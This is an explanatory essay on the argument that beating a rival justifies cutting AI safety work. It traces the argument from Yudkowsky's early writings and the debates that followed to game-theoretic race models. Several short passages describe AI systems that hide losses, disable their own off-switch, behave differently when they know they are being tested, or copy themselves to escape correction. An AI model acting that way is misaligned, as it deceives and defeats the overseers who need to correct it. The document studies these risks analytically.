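# Beating a rival as a reason to skip AI safety work

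## The argument and its terms

The race argument is the claim that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should cut or postpone safety work because a dangerous rival would otherwise finish first. Programmers were already making it in the 2000s. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI as a danger to human survival, reported their objection that if you delay development for the sake of safety, projects with no interest in safety "will beat you to the punch". In January 2026 the US Department of War, called the Department of Defense until 2025, made a version of the argument official policy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum to senior commanders, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

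Yudkowsky's programmers hoped to build a thinking machine from scratch and feared careless competitors. The Department of War mostly wants to adopt products that companies already sell, and it fears an enemy. Both consider losing a greater danger than an unsafe machine.

In most versions of the argument, the rivals are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than that.

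### Terms

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Suppose a firm trains a system to keep its accounts, but the training rewards tidy books. The system is misaligned if it learns to hide an unexpected loss instead of reporting it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways alignment can fail. Designers may specify the wrong objective, or they may reward the right behaviour without learning which goal produces it, since many goals can lead to the same behaviour in training.

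*Safety theory* is the understanding needed to predict that a system will be aligned before anyone builds or runs it. In the 2000s its advocates called it Friendly AI theory. Similarly, an engineer who understands bridges can calculate that a span will carry a forty-tonne lorry before one drives onto it. *Safety work* is broader and includes theory, testing, monitoring and security. The *safety cost* is whatever time, money or performance a developer gives up for safety work.

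An *accident* here is a disaster caused by an AI that does what none of its makers wanted. For example, an AI running a power grid might disable its own off-switch because a shutdown would lower its score, and leave a continent without power. A *deliberately harmful project* is an effort to build AI in order to injure, dominate or destroy others, such as a dictatorship building a robot police force that no population could resist. The two can coincide, because a dictator can also lose control of his AI. Many rivals start out with no intention of doing harm and have caused no accident, but are in a hurry.

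A *lead* is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. If one laboratory reaches a capability in January and another reaches it in July, the first laboratory's lead is six months.

*Enmity* measures how bad a developer thinks a rival's successful AI would be, from 0 (no worse than its own success) to 1 (as bad as an accident) and beyond. The physicist Arthur Compton took a position well below 1 when he discussed the chance that the first atomic test would burn off the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his view that it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies enmity above 1.

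### The five premises

Scholars who oppose racing have already done much of the work of reconstructing the case for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind it: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it alone brings dominance, that national security depends on who gets that dominance, and that someone else is racing or will race. Those assumptions support building quickly. An argument for skipping safety work has to add something about what safety costs, and about the lack of any alternative. In full it runs:

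1. A rival is close to building very powerful AI.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. The rival's victory would be far worse than one's own.
4. Safety work costs enough time to change who finishes first.
5. There is no workable way to slow both sides.

Therefore a developer should cut or postpone safety work.

Much public talk of winning the AI race does not include the argument that beating a rival justifies skipping safety work. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is about the advantage of being first and leaves open whether safety work would forfeit it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the AGI race and to avert the existential risks that would remain for the winner, a view that a person can hold while rejecting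 the race argument.

If all five premises hold, skipping safety work raises the chance of preventing something terrible, and no treaty offers a way to prevent it with less sacrifice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racer's view of the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

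Still, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the premises cover the benefits of haste but not the risk of accidents. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States estimates a 10 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it abstains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A state that puts its own survival first will therefore build the superintelligence.

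That example concerns whether to build at all, but the same figures can be used for a choice about safety. Suppose the United States will build in any case. If it works carefully, there is a 20 per cent chance that China finishes first, and a 10 per cent risk of an accident if the United States does. Skipping safety work halves China's chance to 10 per cent. The careful path then ends badly 28 per cent of the time: 20 per cent from losing the race, plus a tenth of the remaining 80. The hasty path is equally bad if it raises the accident risk from 10 to 20 per cent. If it raises the risk further, skipping safety leaves the country worse off by its own reckoning, even with all five premises true. If a Chinese victory is only half as bad as an accident, the break-even point falls to about 14 per cent. The inputs are invented, so the result is not an estimate of the real odds, but it does show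 that the premises leave out how much skipping safety work raises the accident risk.

The argument claims that a rival is close and that safety work takes time, and these claims depend on each other. Skipping safety work changes who wins only if the time saved is greater than the gap between the developers. A developer with a twelve-month lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, while one that is two years behind would lose even if it saved six months by skipping safety work.

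The argument depends on the claim that the winner gains a lasting advantage. Without one, losing is survivable because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, other nations could catch up and need not submit. Winning also achieves less, because the winner cannot stop a harmful rival from building the same technology a year later.

The argument also requires some enmity toward the rival, or at least a belief that the rival is more careless. If the rival is merely careless, the argument tends to undercut itself, because a developer that drops safety work gives up what made its own victory preferable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate whether racing serves a nation's interest from whether it is morally right, and the moral case depends on that nation's victory being better for the world.

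The premise a defender could most easily weaken is that nothing can slow both sides. If it is false, rushing may still be better than being careful alone, but it is no longer better than every other option. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of a race turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. The obstacle is then that each side lacks assurance of the other's restraint, and inspection might provide it.

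### Why the first developer might gain a military advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for this in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once AI can do scientific work better than people can, its owner can run an enormous number of copies and compress decades of military development into a few years. He uses the Gulf War to illustrate the advantage this would give. A coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

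Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. If AI systems speed up AI research itself, a process called an intelligence explosion, he considers it plausible that a lead of months would be enough. He also thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

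The Gulf War shows what a gap of two or three decades in fielded equipment can do, but there is little evidence that a short lead in software would produce such a gap. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for this. The jump in military capability must be extremely rapid, because otherwise other states will keep pace or intervene while they still can, and it must defeat nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be enough. A state at capability level 30 could perhaps dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A state that has fallen behind can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Rendall and colleagues add the sceptics' point that even brilliant designs must go through procurement and production.

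Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known advocates of winning the race, does not conclude that developers should skip safety work. He wants a lead large enough to leave time for it, with the option of a six-month delay at a critical moment. He fears that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. In his view, a close race would force developers to neglect safety, which is a reason to avoid one.

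### Why skipping theory differs from skipping a product test

If a carmaker skips a brake test and sells cars with bad brakes, people get hurt. The company still exists afterward, so it can recall the model, fix the fault, and learn from the mistake.

Safety theory matters for a different sort of failure, one that appears only once a system is capable enough to escape supervision. Developers need to know how the system will behave then, but they can watch it only while it is supervised. Good conduct in tests is weak evidence, since a system with the wrong goals may have good reason to behave well while its developers can still change it. Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. If a superintelligent system revealed its real goals later, it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave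 it running, and it would be too late to correct it.

A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an essay about a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes this as a gap between conditions in which people can learn from their failures and conditions in which "failure kills the observer". The commenter adds that gradual progress from one to the other does not remove the gap. The essay *AGI Ruin* states more bluntly that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

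This depends on there being such a threshold, which is disputed. *A non-review* itself objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single point of no return, and that Yudkowsky and Soares focus on nuclear and space accidents while overlooking the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. A review of their book in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says the book leaves questions unsettled, including how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If failures turn out to be gradual and survivable, then skipping theory really is more like skipping the brake test, and doing so to win a race is less risky.

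Someone who expects the winner of the AI race to gain a lasting advantage cannot also count on failures that come slowly and are mild enough to correct. As Katzke and Futerman observe, superintelligence would bring military dominance only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and fast growth leaves the least time to notice and repair a fault.

In a milder form of the argument, developers postpone safety work until they have stronger systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the reasoning that researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, and that powerful models could do some of the research themselves. This is a serious point if the stronger model is safe to study, but a much weaker one if that model is already dangerous.

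### Training, release and military use

Discussions of the AI race often treat three decisions as one, though different people make them at different times. A company decides whether to train a more capable model. It also decides whether to release that model, by selling access or by publishing it for anyone to run. A military decides whether to use it, for what, and under whose supervision. A company could train a model and keep it in-house for a year, and a military could adopt one that has been on sale for months without anyone training a new one.

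The risks differ between development, release and military use. A sufficiently capable misaligned system might cause an accident before its maker releases it. Releasing a system lets outsiders misuse it and makes it easier to copy. In military use, even quite ordinary models can do harm if commanders trust one that misreads a radar screen.

The Department of War's memorandum mainly concerns the use of AI. It calls for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, so the deadline applies only after a company has trained and released a model. It also directs officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which concerns the restrictions that vendors place on customers. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department's platform GenAI.mil offers generative AI models to some 3 million personnel.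 Demand for fast adoption can also come with checks. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both the House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill directed the department to integrate commercial AI and to set up governance, oversight and assessment.

Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general technological lead over China, which they describe as the dominant aim in US politics. A country could pursue a general lead through better chips and wide use of existing AI in its economy, without rushing to train the most dangerous system it can.

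Pressure on one decision can still affect the others. The memorandum makes fast delivery of new models a "primary procurement criterion", which gives a vendor that wants the contract a commercial reason to hurry. The vendor decides whether to cut safety work in training, trim its checks before release, or just hire more integration engineers.

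## Early statements of the argument and the first replies

Yudkowsky made a version of the race argument before he became one of its best-known critics. In 1999, aged 19, he was planning a *seed AI*, a program able to redesign itself until it surpassed human intelligence. He expected it to bring about the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours begin to direct technology. He feared losing the race to a war fought with nanotechnology (machines assembled atom by atom), rather than to a laboratory or a government.

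### A race against nanotechnology

*Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a reply den Otter (1999) sent to the Extropians, a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, quotes Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival, "probably less". His most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. On the most optimistic schedule, his own project, Elisson, would succeed in 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. Without superhuman intelligence very soon, he wrote, "we're dead meat", and he said this was why he wasn't being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

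In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) made outracing nanotechnology a condition of survival. By his own dates, AI would arrive five years after the war he expected on the realistic estimates and three years after it on the extreme ones, so haste would help only if the AI came early and the war came late. He still concluded that he should hurry. In a message that January, he had refused to ask for more time "because Zyvex won't wait", referring to a nanotechnology company. In the same message, he wrote that keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of avoiding stupid mistakes, more than of taking specific precautions.

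This early version involved no hostility towards other people. When den Otter proposed a spacecraft, and perhaps a Mars colony, so that some people could escape the danger, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that "there are no differential choices between humans", meaning that either everyone would survive or nobody would.

No nanotechnological war had occurred by the end of 2015. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022) finds a dramatic, seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of Yudkowsky's career. That record counts against both his early haste and his later warnings about AI.

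### Rival projects in *Creating Friendly AI*

By 2001 Yudkowsky had accepted that a seed AI would need deliberate design to be benevolent. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 to build such a system, published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which ends with a chapter on policy. In one section, he considers whether a project that works on Friendliness, roughly what people now call alignment, can keep up with one that doesn't.

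Yudkowsky thought a project that did safety work could still compete with a careless rival, because he expected the work to add little time. Even a project that did all it could on Friendliness would, he estimated, spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on it as on the rest of the AI. He expected differences in funding and talent to matter far more than the time a rival saved by being careless. If he was right, a developer has little to gain by skipping safety work.

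He made an exception for a world with far more computing power than AI requires. Programmers could then breed an AI by trial and error without understanding it, and making it Friendly would take up most of their effort, so a project that skimped on that work would finish first. Humanity might get through that situation with ten leading projects, he wrote, "but not a hundred". Modern AI is arguably closer to this exception, since developers train systems with enormous computing power and only partly understand the results.

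He also argued against waiting because more computing power would lower the skill needed to build an AI without making a theory of Friendliness any easier to find. Each year of delay would therefore let less capable people build a dangerous AI.

Competition also constrained one of his own safeguards, which he called a controlled ascent. It would slow an AI's self-improvement so that its programmers could keep up. In his example, the AI loses its wish to grow and calls the programmers after 50,000 unobserved improvements. If it reaches 51,000, it shuts itself into stasis until they arrive. But he also wanted the ascent to be fast enough to deny careless projects a significant advantage, so a project with a narrower lead would have to move faster and give up some supervision to stay ahead.

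In a list of frequently asked questions at the end of the book, Yudkowsky gave a rule for deciding when to stop adding safeguards. Ideally, he wrote, an AI would be plainly more trustworthy than any human before anyone let it become superintelligent. Its makers could settle for less if the extra risk of going ahead today instead of tomorrow was small compared with the risk of some other catastrophe, such as biological warfare or somebody else's unFriendly AI. For example, if a year's work would cut the accident risk from 12 to 10 per cent, and the chance of another catastrophe during that year was 8 per cent, the makers should go ahead, because waiting would remove 2 points of risk and add about 8. If the year's work would cut the accident risk from 40 to 10 per cent, they should wait.

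That rule is already a limited race argument. It applies whether the rival is careless or hostile, and most of the rivals in the book are careless. If governments outlawed AI research, Yudkowsky expected the leading project to belong to "a fringe group, rogue state", or some other faction that cared less about Friendliness. An AI built for aggression appears only in his discussion of the further future, where he compares each new superintelligence to a card turned over from a deck, with the ace of spades bound to turn up sooner or later. He considered this a reason for the first Friendly AI to take charge of the solar system, which makes it very important who finishes first.

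### Why he rejected regulation and relinquishment

Yudkowsky objected that a ban would let the wrong party develop AI first. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, had proposed in 2000 that "we" relinquish the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity lacks the unity that "we" implies. As computing power kept growing, AI would come within reach of states that ignored the ban, then factions, and finally "a lone hacker in a basement". As a test case, he suggested persuading the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He thought a ban made sense only if delaying AI by a few years was worth letting a state or faction that ignored the ban develop it first.

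He also argued that people who find every threat to human survival equally unacceptable may reject a path with a 20 per cent risk of disaster in favour of a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding the danger altogether and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. That plan ends in disaster about 86 per cent of the time.

He was also sceptical of regulation. He thought a committee would enforce whatever rules sounded strict, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and that no court could verify the properties that mattered. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring well-organised code, which a programmer who doesn't understand the idea can follow only superficially. He thought a review board would do some good if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, but that it would also impose its ideas on all the others. He preferred to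 trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, whom he considered most likely to solve the problem. His own policy was to pick the technology he wanted and speed it up.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that corporations and governments would decide what the most powerful AIs valued, whatever the researchers intended. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He expected the dangerous systems to run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 machine. A government might also seize a breakthrough and forbid the researchers to publish it, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He wanted a public movement strong enough to win enforceable rules and an agency to monitor AI development, modeled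 on the rules for cars and household chemicals.

The next day Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem is "people doing it by accident". A government that tried to build an AI for military power wouldn't know how to give the AI that goal or any other. So people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also thought that anyone who could give an AI any values they liked would know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity. He found it hard to believe that a person with that much understanding would use it for "something so small and mean".

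Much of the disagreement came from different expectations about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself suddenly and far surpass everyone else. He said Hibbard was assuming AIs that gain power gradually, as tools of their owners, with designs that government workers can inspect. Yudkowsky conceded that he might dismiss the matter as ordinary politics if AI turned out that way.

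Hibbard was right about who would own the machines. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest while nobody knows how to align an AI, because a dictator's superintelligence is then as likely to get out of control as anyone else's, and beating him to it achieves little. The reply is weaker once someone works this out, since the knowledge needn't stay with the thoughtful people who discovered it. Yudkowsky offered no evidence that understanding of this kind makes people good, and Hibbard had already described how a state could take the knowledge from its discoverers. But the danger of deliberate misuse, though real, doesn't by itself justify haste, and Hibbard, who saw that danger, called for regulation.

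### *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*

By then Yudkowsky had already changed his mind about his own haste, though he did not publish the story until 2008. In late 2002 he reexamined AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, to the extent they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, and had claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compares this to stepping on ground that may contain a landmine, which would go off however good the reasons for the step.

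The essay combines a claim about how AI researchers think with a claim about what makes a project safe.

Yudkowsky argues that being overtaken feels more real to AI researchers than killing everyone. They can picture the headline announcing that somebody else has solved the problem, and those with companies know that they can run out of money. He doubts that they can picture their own error, followed by "the thud of six billion bodies", in the same way. He writes that he had the same blind spot when he was younger, and compares it to that of a teenager who knows that cars can kill but doesn't wear a seat belt. Researchers who admit that they aren't ready to write code also lose standing with colleagues and the public, which adds to the pressure.

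His evidence is his own memory and his impression of people he had argued with, and he admits that "it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking". The claim is plausible, but even if it were true of every AI researcher, it would not refute the race argument, because frightened people can be right about what they fear. Their fear is a reason to distrust their estimates and check them against somebody else's.

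Yudkowsky writes that he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that a project can be the best in the world and still kill everyone. If the most careful of ten projects has a 60 per cent chance of causing an accident and the others each have a 90 per cent chance, the most careful one is still more likely than not to cause an accident.

A developer can therefore be responsible and still be unsafe. This leaves open whether the 60 per cent project should go ahead if a 90 per cent project will otherwise finish first. Yudkowsky's own rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe. That rule works if waiting is safe, but a rival's accident would also kill the people who waited.

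Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, identified this gap in the comments on the essay. He wrote that cutting precautions to beat someone more reckless or evil "is not wrong" in principle, provided the better chance of winning outweighs the worse outcome of one's own project. This condition holds when the added chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much safer a hasty win is than the rival's, exceeds the chance of winning without haste, multiplied by the extra accident risk. He thought the argument goes wrong when people use it "in a biased fashion".

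Suppose again that the rival's project carries a risk of 90 per cent, while a careful project would carry a risk of 10 per cent and has an even chance of finishing first. The overall risk is then 50 per cent. If dropping precautions guarantees the careful project first place but raises its own risk to 60 per cent, haste is more dangerous than care. If the careful project had only one chance in four of winning, the overall risk of being careful would be 70 per cent, and haste would be safer. Haste is the safer choice whenever the careful project's chance of winning is below 37.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether careful projects can win.

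### Shane Legg's objection

In the same comment thread, Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, summarised Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg expected the solution to take longer than building the first AGI, so he thought a group that insisted on it was unlikely to be first. He also thought that researchers without a concrete design would miss important things. In a later comment he added that the Singularity Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it didn't build AGI first, he said, its work was unlikely to affect humanity's future.

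Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that "outcompeting other risks only becomes relevant when you can provide a better outcome". A group that intends to launch only a Friendly AI can't finish sooner by leaving out the Friendliness, because it would then be launching something else. He conceded part of Legg's point about concrete designs, agreeing that thinking about how to build an AGI might teach researchers something about safety if they treated it as study and didn't set out to build one.

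Legg and Nesov could both be right. If careful groups lose and careless ones kill everyone, the situation is desperate, and one commenter told Legg that in that case "we're all doomed". To turn this into an argument for haste, Legg would have needed to show that a hasty win by his own side would go better than a hasty win by somebody else. Nesov goes too far in the other direction by demanding knowledge that the outcome will be good. A developer who can only reduce the risk from 90 to 60 per cent lacks that knowledge but still makes a good outcome more likely.

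Yudkowsky replied that Legg was wrong to separate safety work from building AGI. Doing the right thing, he wrote, "is not a module, it is the AI", so research on Friendliness is research on how to build AGI that rules out unstable designs. If he was right, a developer can't save time by leaving safety for later, because it will have built the wrong machine.

A later commenter pointed out that a theory of Friendliness could still be useful if another group finished an AGI first, because the two groups might combine their results, at least in part. The winner would have to be willing to use the theory, and the theory would have to work on a machine that someone else designed. A careless winner might agree to use it, but a deliberately harmful project could also take the theory and use it to make its AI more obedient.

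### When the racers are states

Most people in these exchanges were thinking of small groups of programmers, but in 2011 Shulman and Armstrong applied the same problem to governments in a paper for the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. They thought that robot weapons alone would not upset the balance between great powers, since a state that is slightly behind can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. They saw the danger in AI that speeds up research, as Aschenbrenner argued again in 2024. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If the speed-up were large, gaps like those would let the leader secure a monopoly. Governments that distrust each other would then have strong reasons to hurry.

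An accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of winning would go mostly to the winner, so each state has a reason to take more risk than is good for the world. Shulman and Armstrong also describe how speed could reduce safety. More computing power lets AIs think faster or run in more copies, and people can then no longer supervise them in detail. AIs that act at that speed need very general ways of making decisions, which are harder to predict. The states most optimistic about the risk would tend to take the lead. Armstrong and Shulman later modeled such a race formally with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

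There is little historical evidence of how leaders would respond. Before the first atomic test, scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that it was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Shulman and Armstrong observed that this episode doesn't show whether governments would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a larger risk. They thought states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI agreement would be harder to police. Researchers and computers are easier to hide than the materials for a bomb, and a state that cheated successfully might become too strong to punish.

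They also took the danger from the winner seriously, and mentioned permanent totalitarianism as one possibility, but they gave the accident special attention because it could leave no survivors. A state that agreed with them would set enmity below 1 for most rivals and accept a higher chance of losing in exchange for a lower chance of an accident.

### Was theory first feasible?

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala returned to Legg's objection in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong. They described the Singularity Institute's plan as perfecting the theory and then building a safe AGI before anyone else built one. They expected the institute to lose to teams that accepted imperfect rules of thumb. People at the institute had told Fox that their theory would also provide a better design for intelligence, much as Yudkowsky had told Legg. Fox and Sotala answered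 that even a perfect theory would need years of practical compromise before it ran on a real computer.

Events have so far supported what Legg, Fox and Sotala said about speed. Companies have built today's most capable systems without a complete safety theory, and nobody has produced one. But Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures for the imperfect systems that others were likely to build, such as ways to confine an AI before it became too powerful. They did not recommend joining the race without precautions. A small group can develop such measures without finishing first, as long as the leading developers are willing to use them.

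## How rivalry lowers safety: formal models and an experiment

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of an AI race to work out how far competition would push developers to cut safety work. Most of these models use the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race. Mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium because either side could do better by racing.

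### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes an accident with probability 1 − s.

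For example, suppose one team has capability 0.8 and safety 0.5, while its rival has capability 0.6 and safety 0.2. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less capable team wins, and its AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing an accident.

The value of µ determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. Dropping all of them adds at most 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities run from 0 to 10. But if they run from 0 to 0.1, a team that takes slightly fewer precautions beats a far more capable one. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

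A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if any team's AI causes an accident, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity on the scale defined earlier.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

The easiest case to solve is when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

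Since the teams all know the same things, suppose they all choose the same safety level s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The winner's AI works with probability s whoever wins, so winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, and the expected gain is εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause an accident. The expected loss is ε/n.

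If µ is less than en, the gain and the loss are equal in equilibrium, which gives s = µ/(en) and a 1 − µ/(en) chance of an accident. If µ is en or more, the teams choose complete safety and the chance of an accident is zero.

The equilibrium is stable in both directions. If every team took more precautions than at equilibrium, each would gain by cutting some. If every team took fewer, the winner's AI would be so likely to fail that winning would be worth little, and each team would do better by adding precautions.

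With µ = 1, two teams and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race ends in an accident half the time. Each team has a 1/4 chance of building an AI that works, compared with 1/2 if both had chosen complete safety. But if both were at complete safety, a team that cut its own safety to about 0.82 would raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54 and reduce its rival's to 0.33. The race argument is correct for each team taken separately, but when both act on it, each gets half the expected payoff it would have had under complete safety.

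### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. In equilibrium it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is x/2. The winner's AI then has a 60 per cent chance of causing an accident if the winner's capability is 0.8, and a 90 per cent chance if it is 0.2.

Weak teams cut safety so much because they expect to lose, and the extra risk a team takes harms it only if it wins. Slightly stronger teams must then cut safety too to stay ahead of them, which pushes still stronger teams to do the same. Even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of no more than 1/2, the level every team chooses when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

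If every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the runner-up, written ∆. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety below s − ∆, and its AI would then work with a probability of at most s − ∆. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than ∆/e, so the leader sets s to ∆/e, or to 1 if ∆/e is larger. A leader 0.2 ahead chooses safety of 0.2 if e = 1 and 0.4 if e = 0.5, because a less hostile runner-up will risk less to overtake it.

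The chance of an accident at µ = 1 is then:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

In every row, the risk of an accident is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At e = 0.5, full openness is safer than private knowledge, because a leader that can see it is 0.5 ahead doesn't need to give up any safety. At high values of µ, full openness becomes the most dangerous condition. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, the chance of an accident is zero if nobody knows anything, about 8 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 23 per cent if everyone knows everything. This is because the winner under private knowledge is reckless only if all the teams are weak, which rarely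 happens, while under full openness it is reckless whenever the top two teams are close.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share information when enmity and µ are both low and to keep it secret otherwise, but added that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. They were more confident about reducing enmity, which always lowers the risk in their model. Shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims might all help reduce enmity.

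### What the 2013 model leaves out

The model caps enmity (e) at 1, so it excludes teams that would prefer an accident to a rival's success. It also gives every team the same enmity and the same estimate of the danger, so it leaves out Shulman and Armstrong's earlier worry about over-optimistic states.

Teams in the model choose their level of safety once, so they can't slow down to see whether a rival follows, or add precautions after a frightening test result. This matters most for the finding about information, because a team can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up.

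The model assumes that only the winner can cause an accident, so a reckless team that comes second does no harm, even if it would have finished its own AI a month later. If losers can cause accidents too, real races are more dangerous than the model implies. That would also give some support to the argument for racing, because a winner able to stop the other teams would prevent more harm by finishing first.

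### Races in which the players can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research advances at a constant pace g, slower than a racing firm. A disaster is possible only once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. It could then strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

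Firms can avoid the danger by *pacing*, which means advancing only as fast as safety research. If both pace, each gives up some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, so the net loss is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races loses (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how these losses compare with the danger of racing, which the two economists express as a constant hazard, or rate of disaster.

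With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, values from one of the paper's examples, the two costs are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, two firms that start level can't sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did. If it is above 1, universal racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain from a brief slowdown even against a rival that never slowed. Between those values, pacing and racing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm facing a committed racer does better by racing. In the paper's example, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it first waits for its rival to catch up.

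Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms therefore all make restraint easier to sustain. But restraint also depends on where the firms start. If capability is already far ahead of safety research, a leader may race forever even under the strategy meant to produce pacing, because it would take too long and lose too much waiting for safety research to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A firm that secretly breaks from pacing can build a lead before its rival notices, and the lead grows with the delay. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who could see a firm's unreleased models would shorten the delay.

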